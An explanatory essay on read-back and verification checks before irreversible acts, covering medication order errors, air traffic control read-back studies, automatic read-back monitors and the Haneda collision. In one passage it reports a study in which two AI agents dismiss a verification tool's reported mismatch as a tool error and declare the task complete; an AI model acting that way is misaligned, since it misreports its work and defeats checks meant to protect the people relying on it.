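# Read-back and verification before irreversible actions

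## How a misread instruction becomes an irreversible act

Read-back and verification are checks that people make just before they do something they cannot undo. Pilots, nurses, surgeons and the crews who switch high-voltage power lines all use some form of them, and developers have begun to build them into AI systems that run commands for users. These checks are needed because a person can act carefully and competently on an instruction that nobody gave, or on a mistaken understanding of the situation.

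In an invented case, a physician telephones a hospital ward at night and orders fifteen milligrams of a drug that lowers blood pressure. The nurse hears "fifty", writes down 50 mg, draws it into a syringe and walks to the patient's bed. Correcting the mistake at this stage would waste only one syringe. Once she has pushed the plunger, nobody can get the drug back out of the vein. The moment before she pushes is the commit point, the last moment at which someone can still stop or undo an action with acceptable losses. She reaches it with a wrong interpretation, a mistaken belief about what an instruction means or what state the world is in, on which someone is about to act. No alarm sounds as the drug goes in, so this is a silent failure, an action that takes effect wrongly and raises no error.

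Three checks might stop the nurse. In a read-back, she repeats the order to the physician before she acts on it. The physician must then do the hear-back, which means listening to her repetition and comparing it with what he meant. If she wrongly says "fifty milligrams" and he answers "yes, thanks", he has made a hear-back error. The whole exchange of instruction, read-back and confirmation is called closed-loop communication, or three-part communication in the power industry. In a restatement, a looser variant of the read-back, the nurse says in her own words what she understood and what she will do.

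A precondition gate is a rule that blocks an action until someone has shown that stated conditions hold. The ward might forbid any injection until the nurse has matched the patient's wristband, looked up his allergies and compared the dose with a printed maximum. If the maximum for this drug is 40 mg, the gate stops her, whatever she thinks the physician said, but a maximum of 60 mg lets her proceed.

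In a predicted-versus-observed check, the nurse states beforehand what should happen if her interpretation is right, then compares it with what does happen. Suppose she injects 5 mg and waits. If 50 mg is the proper dose for this man, a tenth of it should barely change his blood pressure. It drops sharply, and she stops with 45 mg still in the syringe. The check works only because she divided the dose; a prediction about the full dose would have failed after she had injected all of it. She also needs an observation that would look different if she were wrong. The pilots in the Kegworth air crash relied on one that did not meet this condition.

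### Misheard, misunderstood, or wrong from the start

Hospital staff do mishear "fifteen" as "fifty." The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a telephone order for 15 mg of the painkiller Toradol that reached the patient as 50 mg. In another case, a nurse heard "15 mg" of hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, as "50 mg"; the patient's heart raced and blood pressure fell steeply. A read-back works well against such errors because the receiver will normally repeat the wrong number, but it has to go to the prescriber, since nobody else knows what the order was. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, issued by an American council on medication errors, aim to prevent the mishearing by having the prescriber say "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero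 milligrams."

A receiver can also hear every word correctly and still get the meaning wrong. Cohen and Smetzer's column *ISMP Medication Error Report Analysis* describes a pharmacist who took a telephone order for immune globulin, "150 g for 5 days", for a patient weighing 75 kg. The neurologist who ordered it meant 150 g in total, or 30 g a day. The pharmacy read it as 150 g every day, which would have come to 750 g. A verbatim read-back would have been accurate, and the prescriber would have had every reason to confirm it. A restatement, such as "so 150 grams each day, 750 in all", would have revealed the difference.

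The pharmacist had checked the dose against reference works. One reference gave a "total dose of 1-2 g/kg, given over 2-5 days", and three pharmacists took this to mean 2 g per kilogram per day. The check failed because the reference could be misread in the same way as the order, and having a second and third pharmacist read it added very little.

Sometimes the receiver understands the instruction correctly, but the instruction itself is wrong. In one case from the Pennsylvania collection, a physician ordered the antibiotic Zosyn for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Zosyn is a penicillin derivative, and neither the physician nor the nurse realised the patient should not have it. No form of read-back would have helped, because the physician would have heard exactly what he meant. Checking the drug against the allergy record could have caught the error. The pharmacy normally did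 this, but it had closed that night and staff took the drug from a night cabinet. The patient received two doses, luckily without harm, before the pharmacy raised the problem the next day.

A person who mishears something can pass the error on as an instruction. A patient told her doctor that she took five 30 mg tablets of phenobarbital at bedtime, and the doctor wrote an order for 530 mg. If someone had read that order back word for word, the doctor would have confirmed it. A pharmacist found the dose odd and called, and the doctor changed it to 150 mg.

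Even a faultless instruction can be misinterpreted when the person or system carrying it out has never looked at the thing it is acting on. AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as commands and messages, make this mistake fairly often. *ACCORD* (2026) sorts the failures of an agent running on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The agent had acted without first getting the information it needed in 8 of 30 failures in a test environment of simulated household tasks, and in 11 of 30 in one of everyday apps. For instance, it might find the right note but not read it, then write a program for a format it had assumed. The samples are small, but the remedy is clearly a gate that refuses the action until the agent has opened the file. A read-back to the user would reveal such an error only if the agent happened to mention its assumption.

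### How much evidence of understanding is enough

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that in ordinary conversation, a speaker who utters a sentence has only presented it. The listener must then accept it by giving evidence that she has understood, and the speaker must judge that evidence good enough. Clark and Brennan call this joint process grounding, and it is complete when both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

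Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in. She may not notice that anyone spoke, notice but not hear correctly, hear the words correctly, or understand what the speaker meant. The nurse in the "fifty" case believed she had understood when she had not heard correctly. The pharmacist in the immune globulin case heard the words correctly but did not understand what was meant. In the Zosyn case the nurse understood the physician completely, but this did not help the patient, because grounding concerns only whether two people agree, and they can agree on a mistake.

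*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) ranks five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, a fitting next remark, a nod or "uh huh", a demonstration of what one has understood, and a verbatim repetition. Which of the last two is better evidence depends on the message. Clark and Schaefer note that a repetition shows what the listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what she understood. Repetition is better for a telephone number, since there is little to understand beyond the digits. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. For an instruction like "150 g for 5 days", a paraphrase is far better.

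How much evidence of understanding people need "for current purposes" depends on the stakes. Clark and Brennan point out that people have reason to put more effort into preventing a misunderstanding when it would have serious consequences or be impossible to repair. In Brennan's example from *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a man arranging to meet a friend will want strong evidence that the friend has understood if he really hates being stood up in public. By the same reasoning, an "uh huh" is enough to confirm the lunch order but not the hydralazine.

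People are poor judges of when they have reached the criterion, though. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked speakers to convey one particular meaning of an ambiguous sentence and then estimate whether the listener had understood it. The speakers consistently overestimated how often they had succeeded. Listeners gave them no warning because they were just as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle. In a later experiment, which the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in *Illusions of understanding*, Chinese listeners choosing among four possible meanings picked the intended one 44% of the time but believed they had done so 85% of the time.

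Both experiments used phrases chosen for their ambiguity, so the percentages don't measure how often nurses misread orders. They do suggest that a confident "yes" is weak evidence of understanding. Keysar and Henly also found that overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success in conveying it. This finding somewhat supports the Pennsylvania advice to have a second person listen to a spoken order where possible.

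The failures Clark and Brennan described between people also occur between machines. *PARLEY* (2026) gives pairs of AI agents puzzles in which each holds information the other lacks, and uses Clark and Brennan's theory to classify what went wrong. Grounding failures made up 17.4% of the failures. In one puzzle, a verification tool reported that one difference remained between two grids, but both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the reported difference on "an error in the verification system". So besides running the comparison, someone has to decide in advance that a mismatch will stop the action.

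### What a read-back leaves uncaught

The yield of a read-back is a matter of multiplication. Let p be the share of instructions that receivers misread, d the share of those misreadings that show in the read-back, and h the share of the visible ones that the sender notices and corrects. The read-back catches p × d × h of all instructions. The share that remains misread is

p − pdh = p(1 − dh).

The values in this example are invented to show the mechanism, though researchers have measured read-back errors among pilots. If senders give 100,000 instructions and p = 1%, receivers misread 1,000. With d = 0.8, the error is audible in the read-back in 800 of these cases. With h = 0.6, senders catch 480 of the audible errors and miss the other 320. In the 200 cases where the error isn't audible, the receiver says the right words or leaves out the part she misread. Someone will therefore act on 520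 misread instructions. Even if senders caught every audible error (h = 1), 200 misread instructions would still go undetected.

With these numbers, better listening helps more. Raising h from 0.6 to 0.75 cuts the remainder to 400, while raising d by the same amount, from 0.8 to 0.95, cuts it only to 430. But the sender's attention alone can never get the total below 200. Going lower also takes restatement, which gives a misunderstanding a chance to surface. The formula leaves out orders like the one for Zosyn, which do not count in p because the receiver read them correctly, and no read-back catches them.

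Catching 480 misreadings requires reading back all 100,000 instructions, or about 208 read-backs for each misreading caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a misreading does, and Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, treat grounding as this kind of decision. Their prototype, a computer receptionist for Microsoft's offices, estimated how likely each possible request was and asked a question when the probability of the most likely one fell below a threshold. The threshold came from weighing the burden of asking against the harm of acting on a misunderstanding. Horvitz and Paek (2000), in *Grounding Criterion*, use the same reasoning to set explicitly how much understanding is sufficient.

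With the invented figures, read-back is worthwhile when acting on a misread instruction does more harm than losing the time for 208 read-backs, which is about 35 minutes at ten seconds each. An overdose easily does more harm than that, while a wrong lunch probably doesn't. Questions also irritate people, so Paek and Horvitz had their receptionist assign a larger penalty to each further question about the same request. False alarms, in which a check stops or questions a correct action, also use up people's patience.

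### Why the check belongs at the commit point

*Critical Steps*, a book on high-risk work by Muschara, Farris and Marinus, describes a concept close to the commit point. It defines a critical step as an action that would immediately cause irreversible and intolerable harm if it, or an earlier action, were done wrong. Giving a drug to a hospital patient is one of the book's examples. The nurse in the invented case gives the injection with perfect technique, but it still causes harm because of her earlier error on the telephone.

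A check made after an irreversible act can only reveal what was done. The Pennsylvania collection includes a premature baby for whom a physician ordered 5 mg of the antibiotic gentamicin. The nurse heard 500 mg. With the pharmacy closed, a supervisor fetched seven adult-strength vials from the night cabinet, one nurse drew up the drug and another injected it. The error was discovered when an ambulance crew arrived to transfer the baby and asked what she had received. Her kidney function stayed normal. Asking about the dose before the injection might well have prevented the overdose. The need for seven vials might also have served as a warning if someone had said beforehand what a newborn's dose should look like.

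Checking much too early is also a problem, because the situation can change before the action. Suppose the nurse confirms at 8 p.m. that the patient's blood pressure is high, then gives the injection at midnight. By then the pressure may have come down by itself, or a colleague may have given a dose, so her earlier check is of little use even though it was correct at the time.

Some checks cannot be made at the ideal moment. The nurse has to read a telephone order back before the call ends, because the physician will have hung up long before the nurse reaches the bed. Checks of the wristband, the allergy record and the blood pressure should wait until the nurse is at the bedside. NCC MERP recommends that staff settle any question about a spoken order before anyone prepares, dispenses or gives the drug.

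Many treatments also have more than one commit point. The immune globulin was to be given over five days, and each day's infusion could be cancelled separately. When the pharmacist questioned the dose on the second day, the patient had already received the first 150 g, but there was still time to stop the other four infusions.

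## Pilots reading back air traffic control clearances

An air traffic controller gives a clearance, such as permission to cross a runway or climb to a new altitude, and the pilot repeats it before acting. Control facilities record these radio exchanges, so researchers can count how often pilots repeat a clearance wrongly and how often controllers correct them. This would be much harder for telephone orders on a hospital ward.

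### One clearance, step by step

*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) includes a transcript of an exchange at Kennedy airport in New York in which a pilot needed three attempts to read back an instruction correctly. A controller told the taxiing crew to cross runway 31 Left at taxiway Kilo and then monitor the tower's frequency. The pilot read back "cross runway one three left at kilo", naming a separate, parallel runway. The controller noticed the error and repeated the whole instruction, but the pilot said 13 Left again. The controller then singled out the error, saying "its runway three one left at kilo", and the pilot apologised and read it back correctly.

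The controller's hear-back caught the error both times. The first correction failed, perhaps because the controller repeated the full instruction, which made the corrected item easy to miss. If the controller had stopped listening then, the crew would have continued taxiing with the runway error uncorrected. A correction needs its own read-back because it is a new instruction.

The commit point here is the painted line where the taxiway meets the runway. Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation, note that a pilot who reads back a clearance incorrectly may have misheard it and be about to do the wrong thing, or may only have misspoken. The controller cannot tell which from the words alone, but can find out in a few seconds by radio before the aircraft reaches the line.

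### What pilots have to repeat

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, lists in Annex 11 to its founding convention what crews must always read back:

- route clearances
- any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross, taxi on or backtrack along a runway
- the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, transition levels, and instructions about level (assigned altitude), heading and speed

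The crew may acknowledge anything else without reading it back, as long as they clearly show that they have understood and will comply. The annex also requires the controller to listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy immediately.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Its handbook tells controllers to "ensure that items read back are correct" and specifically requires them to make sure that pilots read back instructions to hold short of a runway. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) reports that the FAA's manual for pilots only suggests that they read back the numbers in altitude assignments and headings. By custom, controllers don't insist on a complete read-back of a new radio frequency.

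Pilots used to read back even less. On tapes from ten American control towers in the early 1990s, they read back only 28% of messages in full and 37% in part. They answered most of the rest with "roger" or something similar, and 7% with only a click of the microphone. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) found that ten years later, pilots talking to approach controllers at five busy facilities read back 83% of messages in full. In earlier recordings from approach control, the share was 60%.

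If a pilot acknowledges a clearance without reading it back, the controller can't check whether the pilot heard it correctly. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, quote a captain whose first officer asked to fly direct to a navigation point called EMF. The captain heard the controller approve the request with "when able, direct EMF", but the controller had refused it with "unable, direct EMF". The first officer replied with only the flight number. If he had read back "direct EMF", the controller would have had a chance to object.

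### How often read-backs go wrong

In the 1990s Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US transport department's Volpe Center, led a series of studies of tapes from working control facilities. For the tower study, a former controller and two pilots listened to 48 hours of recordings from the controllers who handle runways, half from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. Among 8,444 substantive messages, they found 19 wrong read-backs, seven of which the controllers had not corrected. Bürki-Cohen (1995) studied the controllers who direct taxiing aircraft in *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, using more than 48 hours of tape from twelve towers.

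Prinzo and her colleagues later recorded 52 hours of approach and departure control at five of the busiest American facilities, between October 2003 and February 2004. They found far more errors and far fewer corrections. Two of the three researchers checked samples of each other's scoring and agreed closely.

| Recordings | Facilities | Read-backs with an error | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
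| Cardosi, en route | 8 | under 1% | 11% |
| Cardosi, approach | 8 | about 1% | 40% |
| Cardosi, tower (runways) | 10 | under 1% | 37% |
| Bürki-Cohen, tower (taxiing) | 12 | at most 1% | 50% |
| Prinzo and colleagues, approach and departure | 5 | 6% | 92% |

In Cardosi's work, approach controllers and tower controllers handling runways missed about 40% of wrong read-backs, but en route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, missed only one in nine. People often quote the 40% figure as if it applied to all controllers. The samples of errors were small. The tower figure rests on seven misses out of 19, so two or three more or fewer would have changed it a good deal.

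Most of the gap between 1% and 6% comes from scoring. Prinzo and colleagues measured each read-back against the FAA's standard phraseology and counted left-out items as errors. For example, if a controller assigned a speed of "one eight zero" knots, they counted "eighty on the speed" as an error, although no airliner on approach could fly at 80 knots and the controller knew what the pilot meant. Omissions made up 64% of the 723 errors. When they accepted partial numbers and some missing words, the error rate fell to 1.3%. That is close to the rate of about 1% they cite from Cardosi's approach recordings, so pilots probably had not become much worse.

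The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, as the same group's en route study shows. In 51 hours of radio communications from five centres, Prinzo and colleagues classed 71% of read-backs as faulty. Nearly all of these only left something out, typically a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. Just 4% contained a substituted or transposed item, as when a pilot told to climb to flight level 230 (about 23,000 feet) read back 240. A thousand-foot error is enough to put an aircraft at another aircraft's altitude, while a missing "point" seldom matters.

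Chen and colleagues cite this en route report for the 6% and 92% figures, but both come from the 2006 approach and departure study.

The way errors were scored only partly explains why 92% went uncorrected. Controllers corrected 8 of 461 omissions, or under 2%, which is unsurprising if most were harmless. But they also corrected only 50 of the 262 substitutions and transpositions, or 19%. Even when the pilot substituted a wrong number for the right one, they corrected 38 of 128 cases, leaving about 70% uncorrected.

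Controllers sometimes chose not to correct a faulty read-back. Prinzo and colleagues report that researchers sitting beside controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after one. A controller with a radar display can watch whether the aircraft turns and descends as instructed, and step in later if it doesn't. Correcting every slip would also use up radio time that other pilots need. Controllers corrected both read-backs in the recordings that gave the wrong runway, but two cases are too few to prove that they focus on the errors that matter.

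In 150 recorded exchanges between ground controllers and pilots at Kennedy, Chen and colleagues found that controllers let pilots change the order of items, drop "left" or "right" from a taxi instruction, or answer a frequency change with "see ya". Controllers intervened when an item was wrong, such as 123.9 for 119.1. A pilot who says the wrong frequency has probably misunderstood it, which is less likely when a pilot just leaves it out.

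A hear-back error on tape means that the controller did not correct the pilot aloud, though the controller may have noticed the error. The recordings also cannot show how many pilots misunderstood a clearance but read it back perfectly, or said "roger" to something they had misheard. In the formula p(1 − dh), the tapes therefore help estimate h, how often senders correct an audible error, but provide little information about d, how often a misunderstanding is audible.

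### Longer messages, more errors

A pilot has to remember the first part of a clearance while hearing the rest, often while flying an approach. Prinzo and colleagues scored this memory load by giving a point to each piece of information. "Descend and maintain three thousand five hundred" gets six points, two for "descend and maintain" and one each for "three", "thousand", "five" and "hundred". An instruction to cross a certain point at or above seven thousand feet adds five more.

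Between 2% and 6% of read-backs contained an error when the message had a score of nine or lower. The share rose to 19% at a score of 13 and about 37% at 16. Errors occurred in 4% of read-backs when the message covered one subject, such as a heading, and in 26% when it covered four. The increase came almost entirely from aircraft on approach, when crews are busiest. Departing crews read back long messages about as accurately as short ones.

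These rates use the strict scoring, and a longer message has more words to leave out. In the 2009 en route study by Prinzo and colleagues, greater complexity led to more omissions but had no statistically significant effect on substitutions and transpositions, while adding subjects to a message increased both. So a controller can probably prevent more errors by dropping a subject than by shortening the wording.

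Cardosi found a similar pattern in en route tapes, using a less strict count. Pilots read back incorrectly or asked to hear again 1–3% of clearances with up to four pieces of information, and 8% of those with five or more. The longer clearances made up 4% of messages but 26% of the read-back errors. At towers, length made little difference, and messages with nine or more elements produced no errors. Cardosi's explanation is that a pilot who knows the airport can predict much of a taxi clearance before hearing it.

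Faster speech also leads to more errors and requests for repeats. Cardosi and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which pilots made an error or asked for a repeat in 5% of cases when a controller gave complex clearances at 156 words a minute, and in 12% at 210 words a minute. They advise at most four instructions in a transmission, and the 2009 study advises at most three subjects, with route clearances sent on their own. These limits have a drawback on a crowded frequency, where controllers often combine instructions because they may not get another turn soon.

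### Why wrong read-backs get past the controller

Tapes record what people said but not what they were thinking or doing at the time. To learn about that, Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 reports from 1991 to 1996 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System. American pilots and controllers voluntarily send the system reports of incidents, usually ones involving their own mistakes. The 386 reports contained 407 communication errors. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read back the clearance incorrectly and the controller did not correct it. In 25%, there was no read-back. In another 18%, the controller either gave the wrong clearance and did not notice when the pilot read it back, or missed a problem in what the pilot announced.

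These shares describe what people chose to report, so they are not error rates. For example, altitudes are among the items pilots least often get wrong in recordings, but they were involved in 47% of the reported read-back errors because a wrong altitude is more likely to have consequences worth reporting. The accounts also come from memory, and mostly from one side of the conversation.

Similar call signs were the most common contributing factor, named in 15% of reports. A call sign is the name an aircraft uses on the radio, usually the airline and flight number, and at a hub many flights share the airline's name. When a pilot answers a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar number, the pilot may read back every word of the clearance correctly, so the only error is that the wrong aircraft answered. Of 68 cases in which the wrong aircraft accepted a clearance, 54% involved similar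 call signs. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers warn pilots when two such aircraft are on the frequency, and that pilots then give their call sign before and after the read-back.

Pilots' expectations came next, at 13%. One crew had heard that they should expect runway 18 Right, had recently flown to that airport while 18 Left was under construction, and had set up their instruments for 18 Right. The controller apparently cleared them for 18 Left. The captain read back 18 Right, nobody corrected him, and the tower then cleared them to land there. All the pilots were wearing headsets, and all of them had heard 18 Right, as they expected.

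Controllers are also prone to hearing what they expect. In Cardosi's tape studies, more than 99% of read-backs were correct, so controllers have good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. Pilots who are unsure of a clearance sometimes add to the risk by reading back their best guess and relying on the controller to correct it. Cardosi and colleagues tell pilots never to do this, and to ask instead.

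Workload, cited in 11% of reports, leaves controllers less attention for listening. Controllers are often planning their next transmission while the pilot reads back the last one. One controller missed an error while briefing a replacement and listening to a supervisor. Another report describes a clearance to climb to 10,000 feet and turn after leaving 3,000. The pilot read back 13,000 and 2,000, and the controllers corrected the 2,000 but missed the 13,000. Catching one mistake may have made them feel they had finished checking the read-back.

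A pilot can read back the correct number and still misunderstand the clearance. In one case, a controller handling more than 17 aircraft told one to turn left to heading 270, and the pilot said "Roger 270". The controller then told a second aircraft to fly the same heading. Its pilot answered "OK, leaving 310 for 270", which the controller took to mean a change of heading from 310 to 270. The pilot meant a descent from 31,000 to 27,000 feet, and the aircraft came closer to another than the rules allow. The word "heading" or "descending" in the read-back would probably have exposed the mistake.

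In some reports, controllers missed their own mistakes, such as issuing a right turn when they meant left, or a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50. In each case the pilot repeated the wrong instruction accurately. Unlike the physician who ordered Zosyn for an allergic patient, these controllers had the right intention and only said the wrong thing, so the read-back gave them a chance to catch the error. But they had to compare it with the plan for the aircraft, not just with the instruction they had given. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise checking the read-back against the flight strip, the controller's written record of each flight.

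### From an uncorrected error to a runway incursion

AINonline (2008) summarises a Volpe Center analysis of 256 FAA reports on errors by tower controllers, in which read-back was a contributing factor in 30% and communication error in 41%. Bürki-Cohen cites a higher figure from a 1993 conference paper by Danaher, in which communication problems played a part in over 70% of the controller errors and pilot deviations in an FAA database. These percentages are based only on cases where something went wrong and cover many kinds of communication problem, so they do not measure how often a wrong read-back leads to an incident.

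Chen and colleagues estimated that for runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation. An earlier MITRE analysis had found that hear-back errors probably contributed to 10.7% of a sample of incursions attributed to controllers. Extended to the full six years of data, this gave 129 incursions. Chen and colleagues then took one read-back error per hour on each frequency, two frequencies at each of about 500 towers, and a 40% chance that the controller fails to correct the error. They don't print the multiplication, but their result follows if every tower is open around the clock:

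500 × 2 × 24 × 365 × 6 ≈ 52.6 million read-back errors

52.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 21 million hear-back errors

21 million ÷ 129 ≈ 163,000 hear-back errors per incursion.

The true number is probably lower, because many American towers close at night and the rate of one error an hour comes from tapes of moderate and busy periods. Cardosi's runway tapes had 19 errors in 48 hours, or 0.4 an hour. If that rate held on both frequencies and towers were open 16 hours a day, the same calculation would give about one incursion per 43,000 hear-back errors. By either estimate, almost every uncorrected read-back error ends without an incursion.

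Read-back errors do not always lead to runway incursions. Many concern a radio frequency or a taxi route to the gate and are very unlikely to put an aircraft on a runway by mistake. Some pilots misspeak but then follow the clearance correctly. Controllers also watch the aircraft after the exchange and can stop one that heads the wrong way.

The estimate doesn't show that read-back could be dropped, because it counts only errors that the controller failed to correct and leaves out every incursion that a correction prevented. At the ten towers in Cardosi's study, controllers corrected 12 of the 19 wrong read-backs. Without read-backs, those 12 pilots would have acted on whatever they had heard. The estimate also treats all errors alike. A wrong runway in a crossing clearance is surely far more dangerous than the average of one in 163,000, though nobody in these studies measured by how much.

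### Automatic monitoring

A computer could listen to both sides of the exchange and alert the controller to a mismatch. MITRE's 2017 design transcribed each transmission, extracted the aircraft's call sign and the instructions, and compared the controller's version with the pilot's. Comparing the exact words wouldn't work, because pilots rephrase so much. In one exchange at Kennedy, the controller told a crew to follow another aircraft and cross runway 31 Left. The pilot said they would follow the other aircraft "down kilo for zero four left", without mentioning the crossing. Anyone who knows the airport can tell that this route crosses 31 Left, and the controller accepted the answer.

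Chen and colleagues trained their speech recogniser on 127 hours of radio traffic. It got 15% of controllers' words wrong and 32% of pilots', whose transmissions are terser and noisier. These figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do, because the team chose a convenient engine that was worse than the best available at the time.

They then tested one rule on 220 instructions to hold short of a runway. The system raised an alert if the read-back omitted the runway or the words "hold short". Pilots had given 199 complete read-backs and 21 incomplete or missing ones, even though this is the only instruction for which US rules expressly require controllers to obtain a read-back. The system flagged 19 of the 21, but it also raised false alarms on 18 of the 199 complete read-backs, or 9%.

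With a 9% false alarm rate, most alerts would be false because so few read-backs are wrong. If a frequency carries 100 read-backs an hour and one is wrong, roughly as in Cardosi's recordings, the system would have a 90% chance of flagging the error and would also flag about nine of the 99 correct read-backs. That is about ten false alarms for each error found. If controllers already correct 60% of errors, they would get about 25 false alarms for each error the system caught that they would have missed, and they would soon learn to ignore the alerts. To produce fewer false alarms than real ones at this error rate, a monitor would have to flag less than 1% of correct read-backs.

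Some correct alerts would also be unwanted because the controller would already be correcting the pilot. In the hold-short test, controllers had already corrected five of the nine read-backs that omitted the instruction. Ten retired controllers who advised MITRE on the display liked the idea of delaying the alert to see whether the controller corrected the pilot first. They rejected a feature that would have suggested what to say, because it took too much of the decision away from the controller.

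HAAWAII, a European research project from 2020 to 2022, worked on detecting faulty read-backs with speech recognisers trained on British and Icelandic air traffic communications. More recent systems use language models, which are much better suited to working out that "down kilo for zero four left" implies a runway crossing. One of them, SCOPE (2026), detected faulty read-backs with 91.05% accuracy and corrected 96.63% of the anomalous ones.

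SCOPE's test data were partly synthetic, however, and invented errors may be easier to detect than the ones pilots make. Accuracy is also a poor measure when errors are rare. If one read-back in a hundred is wrong, a monitor that never raises an alert is 99% accurate. At that error rate, if SCOPE's 91.05% accuracy applied equally to correct and faulty read-backs, it would give about ten false alarms for each error it found on a live frequency, the same as MITRE's system nine years earlier. Its real performance could be better or worse, depending on how many of its mistakes are false alarms and how many are missed errors. All three projects are research, and none of these results comes from a monitor that controllers use in live operations.

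Call signs may remain a weak point. MITRE's system recognised only 63% of the call signs pilots spoke, and its hold-short test did not compare them. Chen and colleagues suggest matching each clearance to the next pilot transmission, which comes from the right aircraft more than 99% of the time. But the exceptions include cases where the wrong aircraft has taken the clearance, one of the more dangerous errors in the incident reports.

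A monitor that only compares the pilot's read-back with the controller's transmission would not raise an alert when the pilot correctly repeats a clearance the controller never meant to give. It also would not help when the words match but the two people understand them differently, as happened before the Haneda runway collision in 2024.

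## The Haneda runway collision: a read-back that did not reveal the misunderstanding

On the evening of 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Haneda Airport in Tokyo and struck a Coast Guard turboprop that had stopped on the runway. The six Coast Guard crew were about to fly earthquake relief supplies to Niigata. Five of them died, and the captain survived with serious injuries. All 379 people on the A350 got out before fire destroyed it. Two minutes before the collision, the tower had told the Coast Guard crew to taxi to a holding point, where aircraft wait before entering the runway, and they had read the instruction back correctly.

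The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) includes transcripts from both cockpits, timed to the second. The board's second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), adds points for analysis. In December 2025, the board had not yet determined the cause and planned to hold public hearings.

### What the tower said and what the crew repeated

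The A350 was already cleared to land on runway 34 Right, and the next arrival was about 13 km behind it. The controller decided to let the Coast Guard aircraft take off in the gap between them. Four other departing aircraft were ahead of the Coast Guard aircraft on the taxiway, so the controller sent it to taxiway C5, an entrance partway along the runway, saying, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." The Coast Guard first officer read this back by radio, and the captain then repeated part of it in the cockpit.

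| | Controller (17:45:14) | First officer's read-back (17:45:18) | Captain, in the cockpit (17:45:21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | JA722A | JA722A | – |
| Place in the order | Number one | Number one | Number one |
| Action | taxi to | to | – |
| Destination | holding point C5 | holding point C5 | C5 |

The first officer's read-back changed the word order and left out "taxi", which hardly matters. The controller checked the read-back and found no error. The captain's version left out "holding point", the only words in the instruction that told the crew to stop before the runway. The controller could not hear the captain's version. The board lists the captain's omission among the factors that may have contributed to the collision.

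Less than six minutes earlier, a different controller had told the same crew to hold short of another runway, 34 Left. The first officer read back "Hold short of Runway 34L", the captain repeated it in full, and the two pilots confirmed it with each other again. At C5, the controller used the phrase "taxi to holding point", which does not mention the runway. Japanese procedures prescribe this phrase for an aircraft that will depart from an intersection but cannot enter the runway yet.

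### Two meanings, one read-back

The controller used "number one" to mean first in the queue to depart, but the captain took the instruction as permission to enter the runway. He told investigators that he remembered hearing "Runway 34R, line up and wait, you are Number one", and later a takeoff clearance, but the recordings contain neither.

He had also told the flight information office that he was carrying relief supplies, and he thought the controllers were giving him priority. But the controller had looked at the flight plan and decided that a supply flight did not need priority. Departures from C5 were also routine. In a ten-day sample from 2022, 593 aircraft took off from there, 27% of the departures from that runway.

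A read-back reveals a misunderstanding only if a pilot who has misunderstood would say something different from one who has understood. A pilot who knew he was first in the queue and a pilot who thought he could enter the runway would both have said "number one". For a misreading like this one, d in the formula p(1 − dh) is zero, so careful listening by the controller could not help.

The controller also watched the aircraft turn into C5 as instructed, but a crew heading straight for the runway would have made the same turn. The aircraft first departed from the instruction when it crossed the painted holding line, 55 seconds after the read-back.

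The numbering was open to misunderstanding because Japanese controllers number arrivals and departures separately, rather than in one order for using the runway. The Coast Guard aircraft was therefore number one to take off while the A350 was first to land on the same runway. The A350 had received its landing clearance 14 seconds before the Coast Guard crew first called the tower, and the board considers it highly probable that the crew did not know the A350 was coming. They had a clue at 17:45:55, when the controller told another arriving crew that they were second to land. By then the Coast Guard pilots were busy with a checklist, and their base had just called them on another frequency.

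### Would a restatement have exposed the error?

If the first officer had been required to say what the crew would do next, a crew who believed they could enter the runway would have said something like "lining up at C5" rather than "we will hold short of runway 34 Right at C5". The controller, who had just cleared the A350 to land, would have had almost a minute to stop them.

This depends on what the pilots believed when they answered, and the cockpit recording is good evidence of that. Seven seconds after the read-back began, the captain called for the before-takeoff checklist, which Coast Guard crews carry out after receiving clearance to enter the runway. The first officer started it without objecting. The captain probably already believed that they had clearance, because the crew then crossed the holding line without asking anyone. The checklist call alone would be weaker evidence,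 since he might just have wanted to begin early after the change to C5 shortened the time for preparation.

The first officer's belief is harder to determine. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that the first officer read the instruction back correctly but also carried out the checklist. The first officer, who died in the collision, may have shared the captain's belief, or may have understood the controller but followed the captain's lead. If the first officer had understood, a restatement would have sounded right to the controller, but the captain would have heard "we will hold short" from the next seat while planning to enter the runway. Either way, someone would probably have had a chance to notice the error.

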